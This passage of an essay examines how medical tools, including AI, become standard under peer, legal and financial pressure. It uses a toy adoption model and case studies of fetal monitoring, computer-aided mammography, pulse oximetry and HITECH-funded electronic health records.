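A simple model with invented figures shows how peer pressure can spread a tool or fail to. In the model, refusing the tool costs a practitioner $1,000 a year times the share of peers who have adopted it, perhaps because lawsuits become harder to defend and clients harder to keep. If half have adopted it, refusing costs $500. Adopting it has yearly costs too, including fees, training and checking, which vary between practitioners. Each year, every practitioner works out the cost of refusing from the previous year's share of adopters and picks the cheaper option.

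Suppose 20% of practitioners use the tool at the start, so refusing it costs $200. If adoption costs are spread evenly from $0 to $1,600, only the 12.5% of practitioners whose cost is below $200 will use the tool the next year. Refusing then costs only $125, so more people drop the tool. If adoption costs are spread evenly from $0 to $800 instead, 25% of practitioners have a cost below $200. Refusing then costs $250, so more people adopt it.

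| Year | Share using the tool if adopting costs $0 to $1,600 | Share using the tool if adopting costs $0 to $800 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 12.5% | 25% |
| 2 | 7.8% | 31% |
| 4 | 3.1% | 49% |
| 6 | 1.2% | 76% |
| 8 | 0.5% | 100% |

This calculation does not include the tool's accuracy. The same tool could disappear from one profession and spread throughout another because adoption costs differ.

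In this version, the starting share affects only how long use takes to spread or die out. Each year's share is $1,000 times the previous share, divided by the highest cost of adopting, so use grows if that cost is below $1,000 and shrinks if it is above. A starting share of 1% would eventually reach 100% if the highest cost were $800, while a starting share of 80% would fall toward zero if it were $1,600.

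That result depends on some practitioners being able to adopt the tool for almost nothing. If adopting it instead costs between $200 and $800, the outcome depends on whether the share of practitioners who start with the tool is above or below 50%. At 40%, refusing costs $400, so only a third of practitioners find the tool worth adopting the next year, and use eventually dies out. At 60%, two thirds adopt it, and use eventually spreads to everyone. A company that gave its tool away until most of the profession had it could then start charging without losing its users.

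The model also assumes that nobody benefits from the tool itself. If the cost of adopting instead runs from −$200 to $1,400, the 12.5% of practitioners who save money by using the tool would adopt it without any pressure. With pressure, use settles at about 33%, so pressure accounts for about 21 percentage points of it.

Accuracy doesn't affect the model's result because practitioners in the model have no way to learn how accurate the tool is. If they noticed its errors and suffered the consequences, they would have less reason to adopt an inaccurate tool, and it would be less likely to spread. The model therefore suits tools whose mistakes are hard to see or mainly harm patients and clients. It also assumes that practitioners can give up the tool whenever they like. If a long contract or lost skills kept them using it, the share in the table's middle column would fall more slowly.

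The model assumes that the penalty for refusing rises steadily with adoption, which is roughly how a legal rule based on custom might work. Under *Bolam*, however, the legal part of that penalty might stay close to zero until the remaining refusers no longer counted as a responsible body of opinion. Until then, most of the pressure to adopt would have to come from clients or employers.

### Why custom can also hold a tool back

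Custom can also discourage adoption. Gideon Parchomovsky and Alex Stein argued in 2008 that the custom rule deters medical innovation, as Geistfeld explains in his Jotwell review. A doctor who tries something new departs from custom, so she looks negligent if the patient is harmed. Peters reports that university physicians have often told him it was safer to "stay in the pack" and use discredited methods than to abandon them.

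Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen applied similar reasoning to AI in an October 2019 *JAMA* article. According to Ridley's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*, they worked through eight scenarios and found that a physician would face liability only if she departed from the standard of care and an injury resulted. The safest way to use AI was therefore as a "confirmatory tool" that supported a doctor's existing way of making decisions. If an AI system recommended an unusually high dose, the doctor had a legal reason to reject the advice, even if it was right. There was almost no case law on medical AI at the time, and the three scholars warned that the standard might change quickly.

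In a reply to Parchomovsky and Stein, Gibson argued that the fear of departing from custom would do little to slow the spread of harmless extra precautions, because juries see only the innovations that injure someone. Once a precaution had become normal, juries might be harder on the few doctors who left it out.

Both arguments can be right, because they concern different ways of using a tool. A radiologist who reads a scan herself and then runs an AI check has followed custom and added to it. If she accepts the AI's reading without looking at the scan, she has abandoned custom and will have trouble defending herself if the reading is wrong. She has a legal reason not to rely on AI alone, but little legal reason to avoid the extra check. Once most of her colleagues run that check too, she may need a reason for leaving it out. Price, Gerke and Cohen considered this confirmatory use the safest,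 but it is also the most likely to produce doctrinal feedback.

However, the extra check can cause harm. A false alarm from the AI could lead her to order an unnecessary biopsy. If the biopsy injured the patient, the case could reach a jury, and Gibson's reply would no longer protect her.

### Do doctors respond to the legal standard?

Doctrinal feedback depends on doctors changing what they do when the legal standard changes. The best evidence that they do comes from Michael Frakes and his colleagues, who studied states that had replaced local custom with a national standard. According to Geistfeld in Jotwell, they found that local surgery rates then moved towards the national rate. Geistfeld infers that doctors were responding to the new legal test rather than independently deciding that the national practice was better for their patients.

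A change in the legal test is a natural experiment because it does not by itself change the patients or the treatments available. But shared training and medical journals could also have made surgery rates more alike over the same years. To estimate how much of the convergence came from the law, researchers need to compare how rates changed in states that adopted the new test and in states that kept the local rule.

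Frakes's findings support the claim that legal standards influence practice, but they do not show that standards keep rising. When rates converge on an average, doctors in areas with unusually high rates do fewer operations, while those in areas with low rates do more. Doctors in these studies seem to have moved towards what other doctors did, whether that meant more care or less.

A national standard of care could matter most to a doctor whose local colleagues don't use AI. She could cite their practice in her defence under a local standard, but under a national one a patient's lawyer could compare her with doctors across the country. In early 2026, the lawyer would still have had trouble showing that any particular use of AI was customary, because fewer than 40% of physicians reported each use in the American Medical Association's survey.

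## Have tools become standard before they were shown to work?

American medicine has at least twice made a tool routine before anyone had good evidence that it helped patients. Hospitals installed electronic fetal monitors in the 1970s, and in the 2000s breast-screening clinics bought software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms. Both tools stayed in use after large studies found less benefit than their supporters had hoped. The pulse oximeter, which measures the oxygen in a patient's blood through a clip on the finger, also became standard without good trials, but anaesthetists widely believe that it has made surgery safer.

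### Electronic fetal monitoring

A nurse or midwife can check on a baby during labour by listening to its heartbeat every 15 to 30 minutes, and more often near the end. An electronic fetal monitor instead records the heartbeat continuously, through a belt around the mother's abdomen or an electrode on the baby's scalp. Staff watch the trace for patterns that might mean the baby is short of oxygen. If they see one, they can deliver the baby quickly, often by caesarean. Early supporters promised that continuous monitoring would prevent stillbirths, newborn deaths and disabilities.

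Thacker (1989) reports in *The Impact of Technology Assessment and Medical Malpractice on the Diffusion* that electronic fetal monitors were spreading rapidly by 1969 and that American hospitals had about 1,000 systems by 1972. In a 1976 survey, 278 of 279 obstetric training programmes in hospitals used them. By 1980, staff used them in nearly half of American births.

The National Institutes of Health, the US government's medical research agency, gave almost $1 million between 1971 and 1975 to researchers at the University of Southern California who were developing the monitor, but it did not pay for trials of it. Corometrics, which made monitors, also funded research there, and the published papers did not mention this. In 1975, hospitals that billed separately for monitoring most often charged $25, and insurers generally paid. An Institute of Medicine committee found in *The Effects of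 Medical Professional Liability on the Practice of Obstetrics* (1989) that Blue Cross and Medicaid, two large health payers, had set their rates without questioning whether monitoring worked.

The first American randomised trials of electronic fetal monitoring appeared in 1976 and 1979 and showed little or no benefit. By 1987 researchers had run nine trials in several countries, but hospitals kept buying monitors. Coughlin and Huntzinger (2005) report in *ACOG Recommendations for Fetal Heart Rate Monitoring* that the share of pregnant American women who had electronic monitoring rose from 62% in 1988 to 85% in 2002. The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists (ACOG) now puts the share at nearly 90% in its guideline *Intrapartum Fetal Heart Rate Monitoring* (2025).

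Courts treated electronic fetal monitoring as standard care before it was shown to work. *Electronic Fetal Monitoring and Obstetrical Malpractice* (1985), a law journal article, called monitoring during labour "the prevailing medical and legal standard of care". It cited a 1982 case in which an Illinois appeal court upheld a jury's finding that doctors had breached the standard of care by not using a monitor. In two other cases, courts accepted that not using a monitor was substandard but found no proof that this had caused the injury.

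Thacker interpreted the law differently. He argued that doctors should not be liable for listening to the baby's heartbeat at intervals, because a reputable minority of doctors preferred that method. He also argued that a mother harmed by an unnecessary caesarean might have a claim against a doctor who had used the monitor. But he accepted that cases were often decided by sympathy for a disabled child, and that a prudent obstetrician often saw no alternative to monitoring.

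Gibson used fetal monitors as his main example of doctrinal feedback, but it is unclear how much fear of lawsuits contributed to their early spread. Thacker thought this fear probably had little influence at first and might do more to keep monitors in use. The Institute of Medicine committee thought it had helped them spread from the start. Nobody had measured the effect. If Thacker is right, doctors adopted the monitor mostly because they expected it to save babies, and the law then made it harder to give up.

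### What the fetal monitoring trials found

The best summary of the trials is a review by Alfirevic, Gyte and colleagues (2017), in *Continuous cardiotocography (CTG) as a form of electronic fetal monitoring (EFM)*, for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical research. It covers 13 trials with more than 37,000 women. Twelve of them compared continuous monitoring with listening at intervals:

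| Outcome per 1,000 births | Listening at intervals | Continuous monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Newborn seizures | 3 | 1 |
| Deaths around birth | 3 | 3 |
| Cerebral palsy | 3 | 4 |
| Caesareans | 36 | 59 |

The small difference in cerebral palsy, a lasting disorder of movement, could easily be chance. The monitor reduced seizures by about half. Dakkak, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous External Fetal Heart Rate Monitoring During Labor*, report that monitoring 667 women prevents one newborn seizure and causes 15 extra caesareans. Preventing these seizures may not have prevented lasting damage. When researchers followed up the children who had had seizures, equal numbers in the two groups had cerebral palsy at age four, according to Ostrem-Niemcewicz, Holm and Kane Low (2026), in *Intermittent Auscultation for Intrapartum Fetal Heart Rate Surveillance*.

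Some evidence favours the monitor. *A study of an intelligent system to support decision making*, the plan for a later British trial, cites a pooled analysis in which monitoring cut the odds of death from lack of oxygen during labour by 58%. The estimate was very imprecise, with a plausible range from 2% to 83%, and it depended on someone's judgement of why each baby died. ACOG also cites a study of 1.7 million American births in which monitored babies were less likely to die in infancy. That study was not randomised, so the women who went without a monitor may have differed in other ways from those who had one.

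Most of the trials also took place before 1994, and Alfirevic and colleagues rated only two as high quality. The largest, a Dublin trial of almost 13,000 women, gave every woman one-to-one care throughout labour. Nurses who each look after several women may not manage to listen to the baby's heartbeat every 15 minutes, so a monitor could do more good in their hospital than it did in Dublin. The trials therefore leave open the possibility that the monitor sometimes saves a life, but they show that its early supporters promised too much and that it led to many more operations.

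Some of the fetal monitor's fiercest critics are lawyers who defend obstetricians, and their clients would benefit if courts stopped treating the traces as evidence. *A half century of electronic fetal monitoring and bioethics* (Sartwelle, Johnston and Arda, 2017) calls monitoring "junk science", a harsher verdict than the pooled trials support.

### Why hospitals still use the monitor

For *When Evidence Fails to Change Practice* (2025), De Vries, Kane Low and colleagues spent 121 hours watching staff at one American teaching hospital in 2018 and 2019. The hospital's policy supported listening to the baby's heartbeat at intervals when healthy women were in labor, but most of these women were monitored continuously anyway.

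Continuous electronic fetal monitoring saved the staff work. Screens at the nurses' stations showed every trace, so one nurse could watch another's patient while her colleague ate. A trace was also easier to share than what a nurse heard when she listened to the heartbeat herself. About 40 doctors took turns caring for low-risk women alongside some 200 nurses, and one obstetrician said that a doctor had to know and trust a nurse to rely on her listening. Younger staff had never learned the alternative. A medical student who had been on the unit for five weeks did not know what intermittent monitoring was.

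The computer system ordered continuous monitoring for every patient unless somebody changed the order. When a staff committee reversed the default, so that doctors had to give a reason for continuous monitoring, more women who were suitable for intermittent listening received it.

Staff also feared lawsuits, though several said they feared harming a baby more. One obstetrician recalled a mother watching her baby die after intermittent monitoring, and thought an unwanted caesarean was far less bad. This is a serious reason to use the monitor, but it depends on the monitor preventing such deaths, which the trials could neither show nor rule out.

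In *Professionals' views of fetal monitoring during labour*, a review of 11 studies, staff valued the monitor's trace as proof that the baby had been well in their care. But the trace may protect them less than they think. An obstetrician told De Vries and colleagues about a study in which experts approved of the care shown in a set of traces, then criticised the same care six months later when told that the baby had done badly.

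Doctors who leave the monitor off are in an even weaker position. In earlier research, De Vries and colleagues found that doctors who followed their professional association's evidence-based advice instead of local practice often lost in court. ACOG's guideline lets low-risk women choose intermittent listening if they are not receiving oxytocin, a drug that strengthens contractions. So no rule requires the monitor for these women, but their doctors may still face a de facto mandate to use it.

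Other countries use the monitor more selectively. Canada and the UK advise against continuous monitoring in healthy pregnancies, according to *The 'worst test in medicine'* (Caesar, 2025). But the British criteria for continuous monitoring covered about 60% of women in labour when researchers planned the trial mentioned above.

Much of the effort to fix the monitor has gone into reading its traces better rather than using it less. In a trial of 47,062 women, software that helped staff interpret the traces did not improve results for mothers or babies.

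### Computer-aided mammography

The closest precedent for today's medical AI is computer-aided detection (CAD), software that analyses a mammogram and marks spots that might be cancer. Radiologists were supposed to read the image unaided, then look at the marks and decide whether to change their assessment. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first system in 1998.

Some evidence supported CAD. In tests on old mammograms, the software marked many cancers that radiologists had missed. Freer and Ulissey (2001) then tested it on 12,860 screening mammograms at a Texas breast centre. It raised the number of cancers found from 41 to 49 and the share of women called back for more tests from 6.5% to 7.7%. But the study covered only one centre, and its radiologists knew during their first reading that they would review the images again with the software.

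Congress passed a law in December 2000 that led Medicare, the public health programme mainly for older Americans, to pay extra when a clinic used CAD. In Fenton and colleagues' 2013 study of Medicare patients, the share of mammograms read with CAD rose from 3.6% in 2001 to 60.5% in 2006. By 2016 about nine in ten clinics with digital equipment used it. Medicare paid only about $7 extra a mammogram by 2015, although private insurers often paid more. Even at Medicare's rate, a clinic that screened 10,000 women a year would have earned about $70,000 a year from software it already owned.

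Computer-aided detection (CAD) was already common when the first large study of it in everyday practice appeared. That study, *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton et al., 2007), examined 429,345 mammograms from 222,135 women at 43 clinics between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the clinics adopted CAD during that time. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman et al., 2015) compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with CAD and 129,807 read without it, from 2003 to 2009.

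| Measure | Fenton: before CAD | Fenton: with CAD | Lehman: without CAD | Lehman: with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers caught | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

In Fenton's study, the rise in cancers caught could have been due to chance. False alarms also rose, by about 30 for every 1,000 healthy women screened, and that increase was not due to chance. The rate of biopsies rose by almost a fifth.

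Lehman's study suggests that the extra false alarms had gone by the time clinics used digital images and newer software. Perhaps radiologists had also learned to ignore most of the marks. But the study still found no benefit from CAD. Among 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without CAD, using it was associated with missing more cancers. The radiologists may have looked less carefully at areas the software left unmarked, though the study could not test that. Lehman and colleagues estimated that CAD cost more than $400 million a year.

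Neither study was a randomised trial, and other research had results more favourable to CAD. Fenton's 2013 study found that when older women were diagnosed with invasive cancer after screening, the cancer was at an earlier stage if the clinic used CAD. Gilbert and colleagues' *Single Reading with Computer-Aided Detection for Screening Mammography* (2008), a British trial, tested CAD as a replacement for one of the two people who normally read each mammogram in Britain. One reader with CAD caught 87.2% of the cancers and two readers without it caught 87.7%, although the single reader called back slightly more women. CAD might therefore have saved labour in Britain, but in the United States one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so there was no second reader to replace.

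Medicare stopped paying separately for CAD in 2017. It now makes one payment for the mammogram, whether or not the clinic uses the software. The change came ten years after Fenton's first study, and clinics had shown little sign of giving up CAD in the meantime. Newer AI systems for reading mammograms have since entered the same market.

### Pulse oximetry

An anaesthetised patient can stop breathing, or a breathing tube can go into the gullet instead of the windpipe. Either way, the brain begins to suffer from lack of oxygen within minutes. Anaesthetists used to watch for low oxygen by looking at the colour of the patient's skin and blood. But in 1947 Comroe and Botelho found that many observers could not reliably see a blue tinge until the blood's oxygen saturation had fallen to about 80%. A healthy level is above 95%.

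The Japanese engineer Takuo Aoyagi worked out the principle of the pulse oximeter in the early 1970s, and a decade later American companies were selling practical models for a few thousand dollars each. A $4,000 machine that lasts five years and is used in 800 operations a year costs $1 per operation.

Anaesthetists led the push for better monitoring at a time when they faced many expensive malpractice claims. Harvard's teaching hospitals adopted minimum monitoring standards in 1985 and published them in 1986. In October 1986 the American Society of Anesthesiologists adopted national standards that encouraged pulse oximeters, and it required their use from 1990. Some liability insurers offered discounts to anaesthetists who used the new monitors.

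The largest trial was published later still, in 1993. Moller and colleagues studied 20,802 surgical patients in Denmark, half of whom had a pulse oximeter. In the operating theatre, staff noticed low oxygen in 7.9% of the patients with an oximeter and 0.4% of those without. Fewer patients with an oximeter showed signs that their heart muscle was short of oxygen (12 against 26). But about one patient in ten in both groups had a complication after surgery, and the death rates did not differ clearly. A Cochrane review by Pedersen and colleagues (2014), which covered five trials and 22,992 patients, found no evidence that pulse oximetry improved patients' outcomes.

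These results look as discouraging as those for fetal monitoring, but they are weaker evidence about deaths. The pooled fetal monitoring trials compared deaths across 33,513 births. About one baby in 300 died, or roughly 110 in total. Serious accidents caused by anaesthesia are far rarer. Eichhorn (1989) counted ten among 757,000 fairly healthy patients at Harvard's hospitals before the 1985 standards. At that rate, the Danish trial would have had about a quarter of one accident on average, so it could not have shown whether the oximeter prevented them.

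The belief that oximeters save lives rests on physiology and malpractice claims. Low oxygen injures the brain, an oximeter detects it before a person can, and an anaesthetist can usually correct it. Tinker and colleagues (1989) asked reviewers to examine 1,175 closed claims against anaesthetists. The reviewers thought that better monitoring could have prevented about a third of the injuries, and that a pulse oximeter used with a carbon dioxide monitor would have prevented nearly all of those preventable injuries. But the reviewers knew how each case had ended, which makes an accident look easier to prevent.

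Accident rates also fell after Harvard adopted its standards. Eichhorn found only one serious accident in the 244,000 cases that followed, a rate about two thirds lower than before. But if the underlying risk had stayed the same, there would still be about a one in five chance of seeing so few later accidents. The standards required several things at once, including an alarm for disconnected breathing tubes, but they did not require an oximeter. Cheney and colleagues (2006) studied claims from 1975 to 2000 and found that the share involving death or brain damage had fallen steadily, apparently without any link to the spread of the new monitors.

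Anaesthesia probably became safer, and the oximeter probably helped, but nobody can say by how much because drugs, training and other equipment improved over the same years.

### Why the oximeter may have turned out better

Neither price nor professional approval explains why one of these tools has a better reputation than the others. All three were cheap per patient and spread before the best studies of them were done. In 1979 a National Institutes of Health panel called fetal monitoring potentially beneficial in all pregnancies, although it also accepted listening to the fetal heartbeat at intervals.

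A more important difference is the harm a false alarm can do. When an oximeter sounds, the anaesthetist checks the finger clip, the breathing tube and the oxygen supply. This takes seconds and rarely hurts anyone. A false mark on a mammogram can lead to a biopsy, and a worrying fetal trace can lead to major surgery. Alfirevic and colleagues cite an estimate that as many as 99.8% of worrying fetal traces are false alarms if staff treat them as predictions of cerebral palsy. The fetal monitor's $25 fee was therefore a small part of its cost. The Institute of Medicine committee reported an estimate that monitoring and the caesareans linked to it might cost more than $750 million a year.

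The oximeter also directly measures the danger, which is low oxygen in the blood. A baby's heart rate is only an indirect sign of its oxygen supply, and a bright spot on a mammogram is often harmless tissue.

Users can learn from the oximeter more easily too. An anaesthetist who moves a misplaced tube soon sees the reading recover. An obstetrician who delivers a healthy baby by emergency caesarean cannot tell whether it was ever in danger, so a false alarm can look like a rescue. A radiologist who dismisses a mark may not learn for a year or more that it was cancer.

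This kind of learning has limits. Sjoding and colleagues (2020) compared oximeter readings with blood tests and found that the devices missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. Anaesthetists had been using oximeters for more than three decades by then, and although they could see when a reading changed, they could not see when it was wrong.

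The tools also had different effects on how closely staff watched their patients. The 1986 anaesthesia standards required a qualified person to stay in the room throughout the operation, so the oximeter supplemented that person's observation. The fetal monitor let nurses and doctors leave the bedside, and some obstetricians De Vries and colleagues interviewed thought women in labour had lost support as a result.

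Three cases, chosen with hindsight, cannot show which of these differences mattered most, but hospitals could have noticed the differences without a trial. A hospital buying its first fetal monitor in 1972 could have asked what its doctors would do about a worrying trace and how they would later find out whether they had been right.

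## What did electronic health records show about adoption under pressure?

Congress helped mammography software spread by having Medicare pay a few dollars more for each image read with it. It did much more to promote electronic health records, which replace paper charts with computer files. No federal law required doctors or hospitals to buy a record system, but from 2011 the federal government paid those that used one, and from 2015 it cut the Medicare fees of those that did not by published amounts.

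### How the HITECH Act worked

President Obama signed the Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act on 17 February 2009, as part of an economic stimulus law. About 5% of physicians then had a fully functional record system, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act*, which listed high costs among the main barriers. The law worked in four steps:

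1. Suppliers submitted their software for testing against federal requirements. Only certified software counted.
2. Doctors and hospitals had to show "meaningful use" of it, which included prescribing electronically, exchanging information and reporting on the quality of care. The demands grew over time. Hospitals at the second stage had to enter 60% of their medication orders by computer, for example.
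3. Those that succeeded received payments from 2011.
4. Those that did not succeed lost part of their Medicare fees from 2015.

A doctor who joined the programme by 2012 could receive up to $44,000 from Medicare over five years, in yearly payments that fell from $18,000 to $2,000, according to *Medicare and Medicaid EHR Incentive Program Basics* from CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare. A doctor who waited until 2014 could receive only $24,000, and one who waited longer got nothing. Doctors with many patients on Medicaid, the programme for people with low incomes, could instead claim up to $63,750 over six years, including a first payment of $21,250 just for installing or upgrading a system.

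Hospitals received much more. The formula started with $2 million, added $200 per discharge from the 1,150th to the 23,000th, and multiplied the total by the hospital's share of Medicare patients. A hospital with 10,000 discharges and a Medicare share of one half would have received about $1.9 million in the first year. Payments then fell by a quarter of that amount each year, for a total of about $4.7 million over four years.

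The cut to doctors' Medicare fees rose from 1% in 2015 to 3% in 2017, and hospitals lost a growing part of their annual fee increase. In 2015 the cut applied to 256,000 doctors and other professionals, and 55% of them stood to lose $1,000 or less, according to CMS's *Medicare & Medicaid EHR Incentive Programs* (2015).

The next year CMS's *2016 Medicare Electronic Health Record (EHR) Incentive Program Payment Adjustment Fact Sheet* said that the "vast majority" would lose less than $1,000. But its own figures show that 56% of the 209,000 people affected would lose $1,000 or less, while 30% would lose $5,000 or more. At that year's rate of 2%, a doctor who lost $5,000 was billing Medicare for $250,000. The law was therefore a serious threat to doctors with mostly elderly patients but a minor nuisance to those who saw few of them. Massachusetts went further and required doctors to be proficient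 with electronic records to hold a medical licence from 2015.

### How much adoption the policy caused

The federal health technology office publishes the official figures in *National Trends in Hospital and Physician Adoption of Electronic Health Records* (2026):

| Year | Hospitals with an electronic record | Office-based physicians with one |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 9% | 17% |
| 2010 | 16% | 28% |
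| 2012 | 44% | 40% |
| 2014 | 76% | 51% |
| 2016 | 88% | 77% |
| 2018 | 98% | 82% |
| 2024 | 99% | 91% |

These figures make the change look sharper than it was. *The Evolution of Health Information Technology for Enhanced Patient-Centric Care* describes a similar federal series that counted systems with a set of basic functions through 2013 and certified systems from 2014, so early and late years are only roughly comparable.

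The 9% starting point is also misleading, because it counted only hospitals that had all ten functions on a list. Everson, Rubin and Friedman (2020), in *Reconsidering hospital EHR adoption at the dawn of HITECH*, went back to the survey behind that figure and found that the median hospital already had six of the ten. In another survey from the same year as the first, 73% of hospitals said they had at least partly installed an electronic record, though the White House later announced that just 9% had adopted one.

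The best test of the policy compares hospitals that were eligible for the payments with hospitals that were not. The University of Michigan's *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results* (2017) describes how Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha followed 4,268 eligible and 851 ineligible hospitals from 2008 to 2015. They measured the annual percentage-point increase in the share of hospitals with at least a basic electronic record.

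| Group | Yearly rise, 2008–10 | Yearly rise, 2011–15 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible hospitals | 3.2 points | 14.2 points | 11.0 |
| Ineligible hospitals | 0.1 points | 3.3 points | 3.2 |

Adoption sped up in both groups, but by 7.9 percentage points a year more (before rounding) among eligible hospitals, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Health Affairs* (2017). If the policy caused that gap, it accounts for a little over half of the eligible hospitals' yearly rise in adoption after 2010.

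That calculation holds only if adoption would have sped up equally in both groups without HITECH. The ineligible hospitals were rehabilitation, long-term care and psychiatric hospitals, according to the American Hospital Association (2016), and they may have had less use for the software. The eligible hospitals may also have been close to counting as adopters already. Everson and colleagues found that the most common score among general hospitals in 2008 was eight functions out of ten. Many of them needed only one or two more, so modest progress could have raised the adoption rate sharply. The policy probably had a large effect on hospitals, but 7.9 points may be too high.

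The effect on doctors was weaker. Wyatt (2015) reports in *HITECH Act did not speed up electronic health record adoption as hoped* that Stephen Mennemeyer and colleagues concluded the payments had done little to speed up physicians' adoption. In their models, most adoption came from "imitation", meaning that physicians copied their peers or responded to mandates. That category combines free choice with pressure, because it includes both doctors who buy a system because their friends like theirs and doctors whose hospital group has ordered them to switch.

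In 2009, the Congressional Budget Office forecast that 45% of hospitals and 65% of physicians would have electronic records by 2019 without the law, and 70% and 90% with it. Hospitals far exceeded the higher forecast, while physicians fell between the two. Adler-Milstein and Jha suggested that hospitals, unlike small practices, have staff who can work through a complicated incentive scheme. Participating hospitals also received much more money, averaging $3.3 million compared with $31,000 for participating physicians.

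### What was known about safety

When Congress passed HITECH, most of the good evidence came from a few hospitals that had written their own software. In a 2006 review of 257 studies of health information technology, Chaudhry and colleagues found that about a quarter came from four institutions. Only nine evaluated the broad commercial systems that most hospitals would have to buy.

The systems that hospitals built themselves could work well. After doctors at a Boston hospital began entering drug orders on a computer instead of writing them by hand, serious medication errors that nobody caught in time fell by 55% (Bates et al., 1998).

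Commercial systems had a more worrying record. Koppel and colleagues (2005) studied one at a Philadelphia teaching hospital and identified 22 ways it made medication errors more likely. Doctors sometimes had to look through up to 20 screens to see all of one patient's drugs. Han and colleagues (2005) reported on a Pittsburgh children's hospital that had introduced computer ordering over six days. Among children transferred there for specialist care, the death rate rose from 2.8% in the 13 months before the change to 6.6% in the five months after it.

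Something other than the software could also have changed at Pittsburgh over those months. Del Beccaro and colleagues (2006) found no rise in intensive care deaths at a Seattle children's hospital that installed a system from the same supplier, though that hospital had been able to learn from Pittsburgh's difficulties. How a hospital installed the software may have mattered as much as the software itself. This should have worried the government, which was about to set the same deadline for thousands of hospitals.

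Later evidence is more encouraging. Lin, Jha and Adler-Milstein (2018) compared death rates among Medicare patients at 3,249 hospitals between 2008 and 2013. At the start, hospitals with more electronic functions had slightly higher death rates. Each function a hospital added during the study was associated with a fall in its death rate of 0.21 percentage points a year. The study was not randomised, and hospitals that were improving in other ways may also have bought more software. Still, it suggests that electronic records can help patients once staff have learned to use them, and that an evaluation in the first year could miss the benefit.

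Even mature systems missed many dangerous orders. Classen and colleagues (2020) reported on a test in which hospitals entered drug orders for imaginary patients, based on orders that had injured or killed real patients. The average system warned about 54% of these orders in 2009 and 66% in 2018. By then nearly every American hospital had a certified electronic health record system.

### What records did to doctors' time

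The burden on doctors was easier to see. Sinsky and colleagues (2016) observed 57 physicians for 430 hours. The physicians spent 27% of their working day face to face with patients and 49% on electronic health records and other desk work. Those who kept a diary reported another one to two hours of this work most evenings.

Arndt and colleagues (2017) used software logs to track 142 family doctors in Wisconsin and found that they spent nearly six hours of an 11-hour workday in the electronic record. Neither study measured the same doctors using paper charts, which also took time, so the doctors would have spent some of these hours on records anyway.

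Doctors also found the software hard to use. Melnick and colleagues (2020) asked 870 physicians to rate their record system on a standard usability scale from 0 to 100. The average score was 46, which usability researchers grade as an F. Doctors who gave lower scores were more likely to report burnout, although burnout may also lead doctors to rate the software more harshly.

Adler-Milstein said in 2017 that HITECH might not feel like money well spent yet, but that she believed it would in a decade. Her view is plausible given the later findings on deaths. But doctors lost time straight away, and the penalties left them little chance to wait for better software.

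### Certification and supplier contracts

The HITECH Act at least required someone to test the software, but the case of eClinicalWorks, one of the country's largest suppliers of electronic health records, showed how little a test could prove. In May 2017 the company and some of its employees agreed to pay $155 million to settle claims that it had misrepresented what its software could do, according to the Justice Department's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million*.

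The government alleged that the company had cheated on its certification test by typing in only the 16 drug codes that the test required, when the software was supposed to retrieve any code from a complete database. It also alleged that the software did not always check reliably for drug interactions or accurately log what users did. The settlement included no finding of liability.

Healthcare Dive reports that the case began with a whistleblower's complaint in 2015 and that the company had also paid $392,000 in alleged kickbacks to customers who promoted its product. The whistleblower's lawyer said it was the first time the government had held a supplier of electronic health records accountable for failing to meet the federal standards. By then the government had been paying doctors to use certified software for six years.

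Customers themselves had few ways to hold suppliers to account. Many contracts contained "hold harmless" clauses, in which the buyer agreed not to blame the supplier for harm caused by its software. In March 2009, a month after HITECH became law, Ross Koppel and the software designer David Kreda criticised these clauses in *JAMA*. Suppliers argued that they could not practise medicine, so clinicians should be responsible for spotting errors caused by faulty software. Koppel replied that clinicians "cannot foresee" some of those errors, RT Magazine reports.

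He also objected to terms that stopped hospitals from telling anyone about defects, including other hospitals with the same product. If a hospital in Ohio discovered that its system sometimes dropped a decimal point from a dose, a hospital in Texas with the same system would have to find out for itself. According to Penn Medicine, Koppel and Kreda wanted professional bodies to declare blanket hold-harmless clauses inconsistent with professional practice. *Hold harmless clauses in health care IT contracts* (Aller and Weiner, 2011) describes how the American Medical Informatics Association called such clauses unethical in a paper released in late 2010.

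In December 2016, Congress barred suppliers of certified records from restricting what customers could say about safety and usability. It did not ban the hold-harmless clauses. More than three quarters of hospitals had bought their systems before the gag clauses became illegal.

### How records changed malpractice cases

Unlike a paper chart, an electronic record keeps an audit trail, a log of who opened which part of the file, when, and what they changed. A patient's lawyer can use it to show that a doctor never opened a test result, or rewrote a note after the patient had died. A doctor who did look at the result can use the same log in their defense. In *Vargas v. Lee* (2019), a New York appeal court ordered a hospital to hand over an audit trail because it could provide information about the care a patient had received after surgery.

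Electronic health records also create evidence that doctors ignored warnings. When a doctor prescribes two drugs that may interact, the system can show an alert and store her response. Van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) reviewed studies of drug alerts and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of them, often because the alert was irrelevant to the patient. The title of Ridgely and Greenberg's *Too Many Alerts, Too Much Liability* sums up the difficulty. A supplier or hospital that switches off a minor alert risks blame if that alert would have mattered for even one patient, but leaving every alert on teaches doctors to dismiss them.

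A doctor who sees 50 alerts a day over 220 working days and overrides 90% of them will override 9,900 alerts in a year. If one of those patients comes to harm and the case goes to trial, the jury will see a clear warning and a record that she overrode it. It will hear about the other 9,899 overrides only if her lawyer introduces them as evidence.

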